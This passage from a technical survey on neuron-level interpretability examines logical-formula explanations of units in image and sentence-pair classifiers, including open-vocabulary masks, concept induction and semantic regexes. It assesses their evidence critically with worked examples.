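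The test could also miss real suppression that acts only at the same pixel. Blue suppresses unit A by design. Suppose shaded water fills a picture, so that unit A has an average activation of 3. A patch of 48 by 48 pixels covers less than 5% of a standard 224 by 224 image. A patch with neither water nor blue would reduce the average to 2.86. A blue patch would reduce it to 2.77, or to 2.86 if activation is measured after ReLU, so the test would hardly show the suppression.

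Testing other patch positions might have settled this, but the paper's appendix varies only the patch size and the number of images, and the patch always goes in a random corner. With patches of 32 or 64 pixels, or with 50 or 200 images per channel, the excluded concept lowered VGG19's activation by at most 0.04 more than a random patch did. In ResNet-50 with the largest patches, the activation was slightly higher with the excluded concept (0.14) than with a random patch (0.13).

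Scene labels are also a difficulty, because formulas often exclude scenes such as "coast" or "dining room", and a small patch can show part of a dining room without the whole picture being a dining room scene.

A better test of the causal claim for unit 483 would take pictures that activate the unit, recolour the water blue in one copy and grey or brown in others, and compare the activation at the water pixels. Another copy, with blue added only to the river bank, would show whether blue suppresses the unit from a distance. Mu and Andreas turned the water blue in one photograph, and the classifier's answer changed from "swimming hole" to "grotto". This fits the causal claim, but other units that respond to colour could also have changed the answer.

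### The concepts that do suppress units

The least-activating patches give a better idea of what suppresses a unit. Hesse and colleagues looked at channels of ResNet-50 that matter for recognising a particular class and found that these patches often showed closely related classes. For example, one channel that responds to Border Collies has a low activation for Leonbergers, another breed of dog. This would help the network tell similar animals apart, especially when part of the animal is hidden. The evidence is a handful of illustrated channels, and the researchers hand-picked three of the eight least-activating patches for each so that the set looked consistent. The remaining patches showed that some channels encode the absence of several different things.

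If this pattern is common, formulas will miss much of the suppression in such networks, because two breeds of dog never share a pixel. Running the formula search on the lowest 0.5% of activations before ReLU, instead of the highest, might find the suppressing concepts. The resulting formulas would describe where the unit's value is lowest, and their concepts would be candidates for a patch test.

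Encoded absences appear to be widespread. Compared with random patches, the least-activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of the 768 units in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. However, the researchers had selected these patches for their low activation, and the average activation they measured includes the response to the patch itself. Strongly negative values in one corner lower that average even if the response to the rest of the picture stays the same. Such a drop still meets the definition of an encoded absence, but it doesn't show that a Leonberger in the corner weakens the response to a Border Collie in the middle.

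Suppression alone also has only a small effect on the classifier's answers. When the researchers took the eight patches that least activate a picture's most important channel and pasted them around the picture's border, 84% of ResNet-50's correct answers changed, compared with 8% for random patches. But these patches can also add evidence for another class, as a patch showing a Leonberger does for "Leonberger". When the researchers prevented every unit's activation from rising above its original value, the shares fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. Most of the 84% therefore depended on units that the patches activated.

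Overlooking an encoded absence can leave a model's bias partly uncorrected. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on skin-lesion photographs after adding a colourful patch to every benign example. A common remedy for such a bias penalises the model for using the patch as evidence for "benign". With this penalty, the model still classified only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch correctly, apparently because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Extending the penalty to the "malignant" output raised the figure to 43%.

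### Negations that the data cannot test

Sometimes a dataset can't even support the descriptive reading of a NOT. La Rosa and Gilpin give the example of "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", a formula found by beam search. The dataset has no picture labelled both "ball pit" and "dining room", so nobody has observed how the unit responds to a ball pit in a dining room, though the formula seems to mean that it doesn't respond. Only the exclusion of flowers in dining rooms is based on data.

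La Rosa and Gilpin's optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU as the beam search result. They regard the new formula as correct and the beam search result as misleading. The new formula avoids suggesting an exception that no one has observed, but it implies that the unit fires for ball pits in dining rooms, which is untested. The two formulas have identical masks on this dataset, so their scores are no reason to prefer either.

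Pictures of ball pits in dining rooms would show which formula is right. They must be rare, but someone could photograph an inflatable ball pit beside a dining table or add one with an image editor. The same ball pit in a living room would be a control, because the unit may respond only to the large ball pits of play centres. If the unit fires in the living room but not in the dining room, the beam search formula is right, and if it fires in both, the other one is. Annotating more pictures in the usual way might not help, because "ball pit" and "dining room" are both scene labels, and an annotator who has to choose one scene per picture can't assign both.

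In other formulas, the missing case could hardly exist. Unit 91 of ResNet-18 has the formulas "(pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky" and "(pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent", both with an IoU of 0.0611. "Pasture" is a scene label that includes the sky above the field, so excluding sky limits the label to the lower part of the picture. Excluding sky from "tent" does nothing, because a pixel that shows a tent doesn't show the sky. Neither formula is evidence that sky suppresses the unit.

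Readers could spot these cases if each NOT were reported with the number of pixels the excluded concept shares with each concept it modifies. For "dining room", the count would be zero with "ball pit" and above zero with "flower". The optimal search already stores whether each pair of concepts ever shares a pixel, so it could flag the zeros with almost no extra computation.

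## Where the concepts come from

A formula can only use concepts from its vocabulary, and the search returns the best available formula even when the right word is missing. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) examines a unit of a Places365 ResNet-18 that seems to respond to shops and shop windows. The probing dataset, ADE20K, has no label for either. The search returned "trade name" (with "brand name" and "brand" listed as synonyms), with an IoU of 0.093.

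This is probably because brand names often appear on shop fronts. As an invented example, suppose the unit fires on 1,000 pixels, all in shop fronts. If 150 of these pixels show a brand name and another 600 brand-name pixels lie elsewhere, the IoU is 150/1,600 = 0.094. The label covers only 15% of the pixels where the unit fires, but many reasonable formulas score no higher. The unit for vertical rails probably got its odd list of objects in the same way.

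Adding a label normally means outlining the concept in every image of the probing dataset. Reviewers of Mu and Andreas's paper pointed out the need for labelled data in 2020, and researchers have since looked for less laborious ways to extend the vocabulary.

### Parent categories from an ontology

*Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Massidda and Bacciu, 2022) added concepts without new outlines by using WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. Some of its links go from a thing to a broader category, so "cat" leads to "feline", then "carnivore" and eventually "animal". A set of concepts with such links is called an ontology.

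Massidda and Bacciu matched the 672 object labels in Broden to WordNet entries. They then gave each category above these entries a mask by merging the masks of its children:

$$C_{\text{parent}}(x) = C_1(x) \vee C_2(x) \vee \dots$$

This raised the number of concepts to 1,177. A merged mask is an OR, so a long enough formula could express "animal" without it. But "animal" counts as one concept, while "dog OR cat OR horse OR cow" counts as four and exceeds the usual limit of three. In AlexNet, these added parents made up more than half of the distinct concepts that matched some unit by IoU.

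Massidda and Bacciu gave each unit a list of separate concepts rather than a formula, and ranked the concepts in two ways. For unit 196 in the last block of ResNet-18, "house" ranks first by IoU (0.098), well ahead of "shelter" (0.035). "Bandstand" ranks first by detection accuracy, the share of a concept's pixels on which the unit fires (0.63), followed by "pavilion" (0.57) and "shed" (0.47). They prefer detection accuracy for polysemantic units, because IoU is low for any concept that accounts for only part of what a unit does. But under detection accuracy, a rare concept can rank high while explaining almost none of the unit's activations.

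The links can also be used to group units. In AlexNet, Massidda and Bacciu collected 27 units that matched six related clothing concepts. Switching off all 27 lowered the classifier's top-5 accuracy by 8 percentage points for clothing stores and 6 for gift shops. Switching off only the units for "jersey" lowered it by 5 points for clothing stores. The classifier evidently uses these units for related classes, though some of the difference between the two drops for clothing stores may come from switching off more units.

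An ontology would not have helped with the shop windows, because merging masks only produces broader categories, and no combination of existing labels outlines a shop window. Merged masks also keep the gaps in the original masks, so an unlabelled animal is missing from the "animal" mask. WordNet links words by meaning rather than appearance, so it has no category for things with vertical rails.

WordNet's coverage is uneven too. When La Rosa and Gilpin used it to compare formulas, they could not group "cushion" and "pillow" under a common parent. They also had to exclude dozens of categories, such as "object" and "structure", that are too general to be informative. Zhou and colleagues had a similar problem with Broden and excluded 29 overly general words.

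### Descriptions derived from background knowledge

Concept induction needs no outlines at all, only a list of the objects in each picture. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, applied it to single units as follows:

1. Collect the pictures that activate the unit to at least 80% of its maximum (the positive examples, P) and those that reach at most 20% (the negative examples, N).
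2. Link the objects listed for each picture to classes of the same name in a hierarchy of about 2 million classes taken from Wikipedia.
3. Search for a class description E that is true of the positive examples and not of the negative ones. It can join classes with AND, as in "open fireplace AND coffee table".
4. Search Google Images for the description and check whether the new pictures activate the unit.

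The score in the third step is called coverage, and it is the share of examples that the description classifies correctly:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p \in P : E(p)\}| + |\{n \in N : \neg E(n)\}|}{|P| + |N|}$$

In the fourth step, Dalal and colleagues used 80% of the new pictures to check the label, confirming it only if at least 80% of those pictures activated the unit. They used the rest for a Mann–Whitney test, which compared the unit's activations for pictures found with its own label with its activations for pictures found with other labels.

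One study explained the last hidden layer of a ResNet50V2 trained on ten kinds of scene. Of its 64 units, 50 responded to at least one picture. Twenty of these had their labels confirmed, and 19 also passed a statistical test. Unit 1, for example, was labeled "crosswalk" and responded to 89% of the new crosswalk pictures and 29% of the pictures found using other labels.

The new pictures were essential because high coverage did not rule out failure. All 50 descriptions had a coverage of at least 0.96, including the 30 that failed. "Paper towels AND jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new pictures activated its unit. "Fire hydrant" had 0.990, but its unit responded to 6% of fire hydrants and 13% of everything else. A wrong description can have high coverage because a unit usually has far more negative examples than positive ones. With 10 positive and 990 negative examples, a description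 that matches no pictures would get 0.99.

The usable vocabulary is also smaller than the full 2 million classes, because the search can reach only the classes of objects listed for the pictures and the classes above them. If "shop window" is not listed for any picture, the unit for shop windows cannot get that label, even if Wikipedia has a category for it.

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) later tested whether the method carries over to other data, using the scene collection SUN2012 and another classifier, InceptionV3. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 units, and 29 of these also passed the statistical test. Six units share the label "snowy mountain", which is nearly the name of one of the ten training classes.

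Labels are easy to confirm, however, because a picture counts as activating a unit if the unit's output is above zero, and many units have outputs above zero most of the time. (The tables by Dalal and colleagues give the threshold as 80% of the maximum, but a follow-up paper lists the same percentages as shares above zero.) In the case study, the 32 confirmed units responded on average to 53% of the pictures found with other labels. The unit for "fence" responded to 99% of the fence pictures and 78% of the others.

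The statistical test is also easier to pass than it looks, because the comparison pictures show mostly unrelated things. For example, the test confirmed the label "broccoli AND cheese" for a unit that clearly responds more to such pictures than to pictures of skyscrapers and snowy mountains, but a unit for food in general would pass too. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) recommends comparing a concept with its closest relatives instead. If a unit doesn't activate for another breed of dog, that is better evidence for the label "golden retriever" than if it doesn't activate for random pictures.

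*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measures how often units fire when their labelled concept is absent. The unit for "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway, had some output for 85% of unrelated Google pictures. Its output exceeded 40% of its maximum for 20% of them, and 60% of its maximum for 3%. Requiring several units to respond together also reduces false responses. One unit for "skyscraper" responded to 55% of unrelated pictures, but four such units responded together to only 13% of them, and to 81% of skyscraper pictures.

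They mistakenly interpret these percentages as the chance that a detection is wrong. The unit for "buffet" exceeds 20% of its maximum on about 12% of pictures without a buffet. If 10 pictures in 1,000 show a buffet, the unit will exceed that threshold on at most 10 pictures with a buffet and about 120 without one, so more than nine in ten detections will be wrong.

Another version of concept induction doesn't use object lists. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) measured texture, edges and other visual properties in patches of farm images and used these measurements as the background knowledge. On held-out images, they validated 27% of 48,013 pairs of a unit and a property, with rates of 40% in the middle layers and 12% in the deep ones. Such properties could describe patterns that no annotator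 has named, but a reader has to work out what a particular texture value looks like. The low rate in deep layers also suggests that units there respond to things these measures don't capture.

### Masks from a word list

La Rosa and Gilpin's own solution for the shop-window unit was to let another network draw the outlines. An open-vocabulary segmentation model takes a picture and a list of words, and assigns to each pixel the word that fits best. It builds on a network trained to match images with text, so it can handle words that were never among its training labels. La Rosa and Gilpin mainly used a model called CAT-Seg. Their procedure needs unlabelled images and a word list:

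1. The user writes down the concepts and divides them into subsets, such as species, colours and body parts. No concept may appear in two subsets.
2. The segmentation model goes through all the images once per subset and assigns one concept from that subset to each pixel. This gives a mask for every concept.
3. K-Means divides the unit's activations into five activation ranges, and beam search with MMESH finds the best formula of up to three concepts for each range.
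4. The user inspects the results and can change the word list. The model then has to redo the masks for the subsets that changed.

Each pixel gets only one concept from each subset, so masks from the same subset never overlap. AND and AND NOT are therefore useful only for combining concepts from different subsets, such as a colour and a body part.

La Rosa and Gilpin first checked how much they lose by replacing human annotators. They explained all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of the Places365 ResNet-18, using ADE20K images and the dataset's own labels as the word list. They also tried a closed-vocabulary model, which recognises only the classes in its training data (here COCO, a collection of everyday photographs). The table shows the average IoU and how often the formulas from human and open-vocabulary masks used the same labels:

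| Activation range | Human masks | Closed vocabulary | Open vocabulary | Labels in common (human and open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 56% |

The open-vocabulary and human-annotated masks give similar scores in every range. In the highest range, the open-vocabulary masks score slightly better, but only 56% of the labels agree. Agreement is higher in the low ranges, but it means less because many units there get the same default formulas whichever masks the search uses.

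Some of the disagreement is harmless. One unit's label was "CD player" with human masks and "video player" with the model's masks, probably for the same kind of device. In other cases one concept usually appears in the same pictures as the other, as traffic lights do with roads. However, about 19% of the concepts have little or no such connection, so the two sets of masks led to quite different descriptions with similar scores. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the segmentation model, because formulas with nearly equal scores can differ widely even on the same masks, and La Rosa and Gilpin did not measure how well the labels would agree if two groups of people annotated the images.

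### Explaining a bird classifier

The method is meant to explain networks for which no suitable annotations exist. La Rosa and Gilpin's example is a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species in CUB, a collection of bird photographs. They took the word list from the categories in CUB's annotations (species, colours, shapes, parts and patterns), added the ADE20K labels for backgrounds, and refined the list several times. Small changes of wording mattered, and writing "bird's wing" instead of "wing", for example, improved the masks.

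One alternative is to show the bird classifier the ADE20K images and use their human masks. This produced formulas with concepts such as "pool table" and "car". The match for "pool table" had an IoU of 0.328, several times the average for any of the methods in the highest range. The unit may really fire on pictures of pool tables, but that doesn't help explain how the network tells birds apart. A high IoU therefore doesn't guarantee that a label is a useful explanation.

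The closed-vocabulary model has the opposite problem. Its formulas are relevant to the photographs but hardly go beyond "bird". In the highest activation range, they cover 67% of the pixels where the units fire, but the units fire on only 3% of the pixels that the formulas match. Their average IoU in this range is 0.029, compared with 0.052 for the ADE20K formulas and 0.077 for the open-vocabulary ones.

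La Rosa and Gilpin then asked 100 people to judge formulas for the highest activation range. They recruited the participants online for their experience with AI evaluation tasks and showed them pictures in which only the regions where a unit fired were visible. Participants rated, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), how many of a formula's concepts appeared in those regions (alignment), had the right level of detail (precision) and helped with the classifier's task (relevance). The researchers discarded three responses that took less than ten minutes.

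| Classifier | Masks | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | Human | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Places365 | Closed vocabulary | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Places365 | Open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | Human (ADE20K images) | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds | Closed vocabulary | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | Open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The large difference is in relevance on birds, where the open-vocabulary formulas scored 4.30. Much of that difference probably comes from the word list. Nearly any formula made of species names and body parts would seem relevant to telling birds apart, even if it had nothing to do with the unit. Including some formulas made of random bird words would have shown how large this effect is.

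Alignment is a better test of whether a formula fits its unit, and the closed-vocabulary method scored highest on it, with 3.83 against 3.32. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute this to the word "bird", which is true of every picture. Many of the closed-vocabulary formulas also contain only that concept, so participants had to choose between "all" and "none" and tended to choose "all". This explanation is plausible, but the open-vocabulary formulas still scored barely higher on alignment than the formulas about pool tables and cars. The comparison is also rough, because participants judged each method on different units, and only 20 per classifier. La Rosa and Gilpin think that numerical measures should remain the main way to evaluate formulas.

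### When the segmentation model is wrong

When a segmentation model produces the masks, the IoU measures how well a unit matches that model's output, so the model's mistakes enter the explanation. In the ADE20K comparison, for instance, the model often mislabeled upright tanks as arcade machines.

La Rosa and Gilpin argue that the search protects the user from unsuitable words. If someone adds a concept that doesn't match the unit, its mask will overlap poorly with the activations and the search will discard it. This works if the mask is accurate or its errors are unrelated to the unit, but not if the errors fall where the unit fires. Suppose a unit fires on 100 pixels of tanks, and the model that makes the masks labels 80 of them as "arcade machine", along with 20 pixels of a real one. The IoU is 80/120 = 0.67, although with a correct mask it would be 0, so the search selects the wrong word.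 Such coincidences may be common, since two networks trained on similar photographs could easily confuse the same things.

Gaps in the word list create errors of this kind. A human annotator can leave a pixel without a label, but the segmentation model must assign it one from the list. If "shop window" is missing, the model assigns the pixels of shop windows to other concepts, which distorts the masks for those concepts. This may be why the method did badly on Pascal VOC, a dataset with labels for only 20 kinds of object. In the highest activation range on that dataset, human masks scored 0.077 and open-vocabulary masks scored 0.051. Adding "background" and "other" to the list can help, depending on how the segmentation model was trained.

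The argument also assumes that adding a word doesn't change the other masks, which isn't always true. The model reassigns pixels among all the words in the subset, so some of an old word's pixels can go to the new one. This can change the winning formula even if the new word isn't in it. La Rosa and Gilpin warn of this effect, though in their experiments it changed only the excluded concepts, such as "car" in "cat AND NOT car".

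The method still misses some concepts even when the user thinks of the right word. Segmentation models are trained mainly on objects, with prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by the object's name, so they are poor at recognising patterns. A unit that detects vertical rails would therefore still be hard to label. "Animal" and "cat" also can't be in the same subset of words, because the model would have to assign each cat to only one of them. Memory limits the number of words per subset, so the user can't simply test the 10,000 most common words in English.

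When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing words for the shop-window unit, the new concepts entered the formula and the IoU rose. But they had chosen the words after looking at images that activate the unit, and they computed the new score on the same dataset. A fairer test would use new images, with shop windows outlined by hand in at least a few of them. Repeating the search with masks from a different segmentation model would also help. La Rosa and Gilpin tried five models and found similar average scores on ADE20K, but they did not report whether the formulas were the same.

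## Formulas for units in language models

Vocabularies are easier to build for text than for images, because a program can check whether a word appears in a sentence, so nobody has to outline concepts by hand. Mu and Andreas used such a vocabulary in the other half of their 2020 study to explain the units of a classifier for pairs of sentences.

The classifier performs natural language inference (NLI). It reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For example, if the premise describes a man working with flowers and the hypothesis describes women working with flowers, the expected answer is "contradiction".

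### Turning sentence pairs into masks

The network is a BiLSTM, an older design that processes each sentence in both directions and turns it into 512 numbers. It combines the numbers for the two sentences with their products and differences, then passes these 2,048 values through two layers of 1,024 units and a final layer that outputs the answer. It was trained on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. Mu and Andreas explained the second of the 1,024-unit layers because the units that process the sentences detect single words and are far from the output layer.

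Each input is now a whole sentence pair, and the probing dataset is the 10,000 pairs in SNLI's validation set. A mask is therefore a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, and there is no activation map to enlarge.

The vocabulary has a little over 4,000 concepts, about four times as many as for images. Each of the 2,000 most common words gives two concepts, one for its presence in the premise and one for its presence in the hypothesis. Parts of speech, such as singular nouns and adjectives, also give two concepts each, in the same way. Four more concepts record whether the sentences overlap by more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, where the overlap is the IoU of their sets of words. "A dog runs" and "A dog sleeps" share two of their four distinct words, so their overlap is 50%.

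Formulas use AND, OR and NOT as before, plus an operator called NEIGHBORS, which replaces a word with an OR of the five words closest to it:

$$\mathrm{NEIGHBORS}(C)(x) = \bigvee_{C' \in \mathcal{N}(C)} C'(x)$$

The set 𝒩(C) comes from GloVe, a table of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. Like the parent categories from WordNet, NEIGHBORS covers several words but counts as only one. But words with opposite meanings often occur in the same contexts, so the neighbours of "man" are likely to include "woman". The operator would then not help describe a unit that responds differently to the two.

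A unit counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero, rather than only when the activation is in the unit's top 0.5%. Mu and Andreas left out units that fire on fewer than 500 of the 10,000 pairs, including many that never fire. They don't state how many units remained, but their counts of repeated formulas add up to 76, so the analysis covers only about 7% of the layer.

### Shortcuts in the formulas

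The table shows some of the formulas of up to five concepts. "P" stands for the premise and "H" for the hypothesis, so "H:man" means that the hypothesis contains the word "man". The last column gives the answer with the largest positive weight from the unit.

| Unit | Formula | IoU | Answer favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 870 | (((NOT H:man AND P:man) OR H:eating) AND NOT P:woman) OR H:dancing | 0.123 | contradiction |
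| 15 | (H:eating OR H:sitting OR H:sleeping OR H:sits) AND NOT P:sits | 0.239 | contradiction |
| 133 | NEIGHBORS(H:couch) OR H:inside OR H:home OR H:indoors OR H:eating | 0.202 | contradiction |
| 99 | (NOT H:adjective AND overlap above 75% AND NOT P:people) OR P:basket OR P:tv | 0.118 | entailment |
| 362 | H:outdoors OR H:outside OR H:near OR H:there OR H:not | 0.188 | entailment |
| 302 | H:for OR H:to OR H:home OR H:after OR H:their | 0.226 | neutral |

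Most of these formulas describe shortcuts. Unit 870 fires when a man in the premise is missing from the hypothesis, which often signals a contradiction. Unit 15 fires when someone is sitting, eating or sleeping in the hypothesis, almost regardless of the premise. Unit 99 signals entailment when the hypothesis repeats the premise's words.

Because the explained layer is the last one before the answer, we can calculate a unit's contribution. The unit adds its activation times its fixed weight for each answer to that answer's score, and a difference of d between two scores multiplies the odds between the answers by e^d. For one pair, unit 15 has an activation of 30.68, with weights of 0.086 for contradiction and −0.083 for entailment. This adds a difference of 5.2 between the scores, so the unit alone multiplies the odds of contradiction over entailment by about 180.

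The shortcuts come from how people built the dataset. Crowd workers saw a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each answer. Many used the same tricks. An easy way to contradict a caption about an activity is to write that the person is asleep. Adding a purpose ("to impress his girlfriend") gives a statement that may or may not be true, and "outdoors" is a safe guess when the statement has to be true. Researchers call such regularities annotation artefacts.

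Gururangan and colleagues had measured these artefacts in 2018 using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and an answer c occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{P(w, c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

Mu and Andreas found the two words most strongly tied to contradiction, "nobody" and "sleeping", in their formulas. "Sleeping" is in the formula for unit 15, and they describe unit 39 as a detector of "nobody" in the hypothesis. Earlier work had shown that NLI models rely on shortcuts of this kind, and the formulas show that some of these shortcuts correspond to individual units.

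However, the evidence for unit 39 has a problem. Its formula is "H:nobody AND NOT P:hair AND NOT P:adverb AND NOT P:'s", with an IoU of 0.465. The unit fires on at least 500 pairs, so the formula must hold on at least 233 of them to score that high. "Nobody" would then have to appear in more than 2% of all hypotheses, which is hard to believe for such an unusual word. The formula may be missing a NOT before "nobody", and would then describe most ordinary pairs. The classifier does associate the word with contradiction, since adding it to a hypothesis changed the answer in one of the edited pairs.

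Even the clearer formulas miss some of the pairs that activate their units strongly. One pair shown for unit 870 has a "guy" in the premise and a woman in the hypothesis, but the formula requires the word "man". One pair shown for unit 99 has an overlap of about 50%, below the 75% in the formula. The descriptions "gender-sensitive" and "high overlap" that Mu and Andreas give these units are more accurate than the formulas, but a person had to write them after reading the examples.

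The concepts also ignore word order. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, describes the method as relating the presence of input words to the activation of a single unit. The hypotheses "the dog chases the man" and "the man chases the dog" contain the same words, so any formula over this vocabulary gives the same result for both, even if the unit responds to only one.

### High scores for uninformative formulas

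Unit 473 has the highest IoU of the units illustrated in the main text, at 0.586. Its formula is roughly "the premise contains a noun, and the hypothesis does not contain 'sleeping', 'alone' or 'nobody'". Almost every pair satisfies this formula, and Mu and Andreas call the unit "unclear".

A formula that holds for every pair has an IoU equal to the share of pairs on which the unit fires, and here that share can be more than half. The colour formulas in the lowest activation ranges of image units get high scores for the same reason.

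Single labels are affected most. Of the 76 units, 17 have the label "the premise contains a singular noun" and 14 have "the hypothesis contains a singular noun". These labels probably reflect how often the units fire more than what they detect. Longer formulas start from similar concepts and then exclude words, and some begin with a NOT, as in "NOT overlap above 50% AND P:noun". Starting with a NOT makes sense for units that fire on a large share of the pairs, but it would be useless for image units.

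As formulas grow, the IoU in the image model improves little after about ten concepts, but in the language model it is still rising past 30. One likely reason is that each word covers only a few pairs, so it takes many words to describe a pattern like "the hypothesis adds a purpose".

Chance could produce the same pattern. Suppose a formula has an IoU of 0.118, like unit 99's, and a word occurs in ten pairs that the formula doesn't cover. If the unit fires on two of the ten, adding the word with OR increases the intersection by 2 and the union by 8, which raises the score because 2/8 is higher than 0.118. If the unit fires on 10% of pairs regardless of the word, it will fire on at least two of the ten about 26% of the time. With thousands of words to choose from, the search will nearly always find some that raise the score by luck. "Basket" and "tv" in the formula for unit 99 could well be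 examples. Scoring the formulas on SNLI's separate test set would show how much of the rise past length 30 is real.

### Well-explained units and accuracy

Mu and Andreas then asked whether a model is more accurate when its well-explained units are active. For each unit, they measured the model's accuracy on the inputs where the unit fires and correlated it with the IoU of the unit's formula.

| Model | Formula length | Correlation (r) | With longer formulas |
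|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 10 | 0.31 | becomes stronger |
| Sentence-pair classifier | 3 | −0.60 | becomes weaker |

The image classifier is more accurate when better-explained units fire, but the sentence-pair classifier is less accurate when they do. IoU accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between image units and 36% between sentence units, based on the squared correlations.

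Mu and Andreas attribute the opposite signs to the different concept vocabularies. The image concepts are things that annotators considered relevant to a scene, so a unit that matches them has probably learned something useful. The language concepts are single words and overlap counts, which are too simple to determine whether one sentence follows from another, so a unit that they describe well is probably using a shortcut. On this view, whether interpretability goes with higher or lower accuracy depends on which concepts the researchers searched for.

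This is a sensible reading, and the formulas for individual units support it. But the correlation for the sentence-pair model has another possible explanation. A unit that fires often gets a high IoU from an uninformative formula, and the model's accuracy when that unit fires has to be close to its overall accuracy, because the unit fires on a large share of all pairs. A unit that fires rarely may respond only to clear-cut pairs, on which the model is usually right. The correlation would then be negative even if no unit used a shortcut. It would also be strongest for short formulas, as Mu and Andreas observed, because their IoU depends most on how often the unit fires. Repeating the analysis among units that fire about equally often would separate the two explanations.

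Image units all fire on 0.5% of pixels, so they don't have this problem. They have a different one, because the concepts include scene names that are close to the classifier's own classes. A unit that matches "bathroom" fires mainly in pictures of bathrooms. If bathrooms are easy to recognise, the unit will have both a high IoU and a high accuracy, whether or not the classifier's predictions depend on it.

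A correlation over units can't show that a unit causes right or wrong answers. Showing this would require switching units off or training a model to have more units of one kind. Mu and Andreas leave related questions open, such as whether pruning a network removes its lower-quality units and whether rewarding interpretable units during training improves accuracy. The comparison also involves only two models, which differ in architecture, task and cut-off as well as in vocabulary.

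### Little direct work on transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and researchers have rarely searched for AND/OR/NOT formulas over labelled concepts to explain transformer units. Kopf and colleagues describe the formula method as requiring segmentation masks and applying mainly to convolutional units. The SNLI experiment shows that the method needs neither masks nor convolutional units, but the description fits how researchers have used it since.

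Finding logical formulas for a language model's units is difficult partly because it requires text labeled with concepts. The units activate on individual tokens (words or pieces of words), and what they respond to often depends on the preceding text. A program can easily check for words from a list of common words, but someone would need to label a large body of text for a concept such as "irony" or "legal argument". Most researchers have instead used another language model to describe, in ordinary language, the text that activates a unit.

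The choice of dataset can also make an explanation misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that units of BERT, an early transformer, often show a strong, consistent pattern on one dataset that misrepresents what they respond to in general, and recommends testing every hypothesis on several datasets. Formulas found using SNLI carry the same risk, because SNLI consists almost entirely of photo captions and sentences written about them.

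The method in *Neuron to Graph* (2023) is probably the most similar to the formulas for transformer units. It converts the text that activates a unit into a graph of tokens and uses the graph to predict where the unit will fire in other text. *N2G* (2023), an earlier paper on the method, includes a graph for a unit that fires on "except" when one of several other tokens comes before it. As a formula, this would be something like "(A OR B OR C) followed by 'except'".

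Like a formula, a graph can be scored against real activations. Precision is the share of predicted positions where the unit fires, and it corresponds to detection accuracy. Recall is the share of firing positions that the graph predicts, and it corresponds to activation coverage. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), both are high in early layers and gradually fall in later ones. We would expect this if units in early layers respond to particular tokens and units in later layers respond to meanings that many different tokens can express.

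### A description language with word order

A more recent method still uses a language model to write the descriptions but restricts what it can write. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a small formal language for these descriptions, modelled on regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. They looked through thousands of sparse autoencoder features and added an element to the language whenever they saw a recurring pattern it couldn't express.

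| Element | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Anything in a category of meaning | "red" and "blue", for the field of colours |
| Context | A pattern, but only in a given setting | "Green" in "Green Party", for colours in politics |
| Sequence | Patterns in a fixed order | a time followed by "p.m." |
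| Alternation | Either of two patterns | "and" or "or" |
| Optional | A pattern that may be missing | "a daisy" and "a red rose", with an optional colour |

Alternation works like OR, and context is similar to AND. Sequence adds word order, which the SNLI formulas lack. The language has no NOT, so it can't describe a feature that responds to all URLs except those of one website.

GPT-4o-mini, a language model, writes each description from the ten examples that activate the feature most. It does not search over possible patterns, so the one it writes is not guaranteed to be the best available. A field also has no fixed mask, so the reader has to decide whether "guitarist" belongs to the field "musician". That decision matters for one feature, which responds to the names of famous musicians but not to the word "guitarist".

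Boggust and colleagues compared the patterns with two common methods for generating descriptions in ordinary language, using 100 features per layer from each of three feature sets in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. The patterns were about as accurate on six measures, but statistical tests confirmed this, within a margin of 5%, for only five of the 18 combinations of measure and feature set. In nine combinations, the patterns were significantly better than one of the two methods. GPT-4o-mini also did the scoring, and it sometimes misread the notation.

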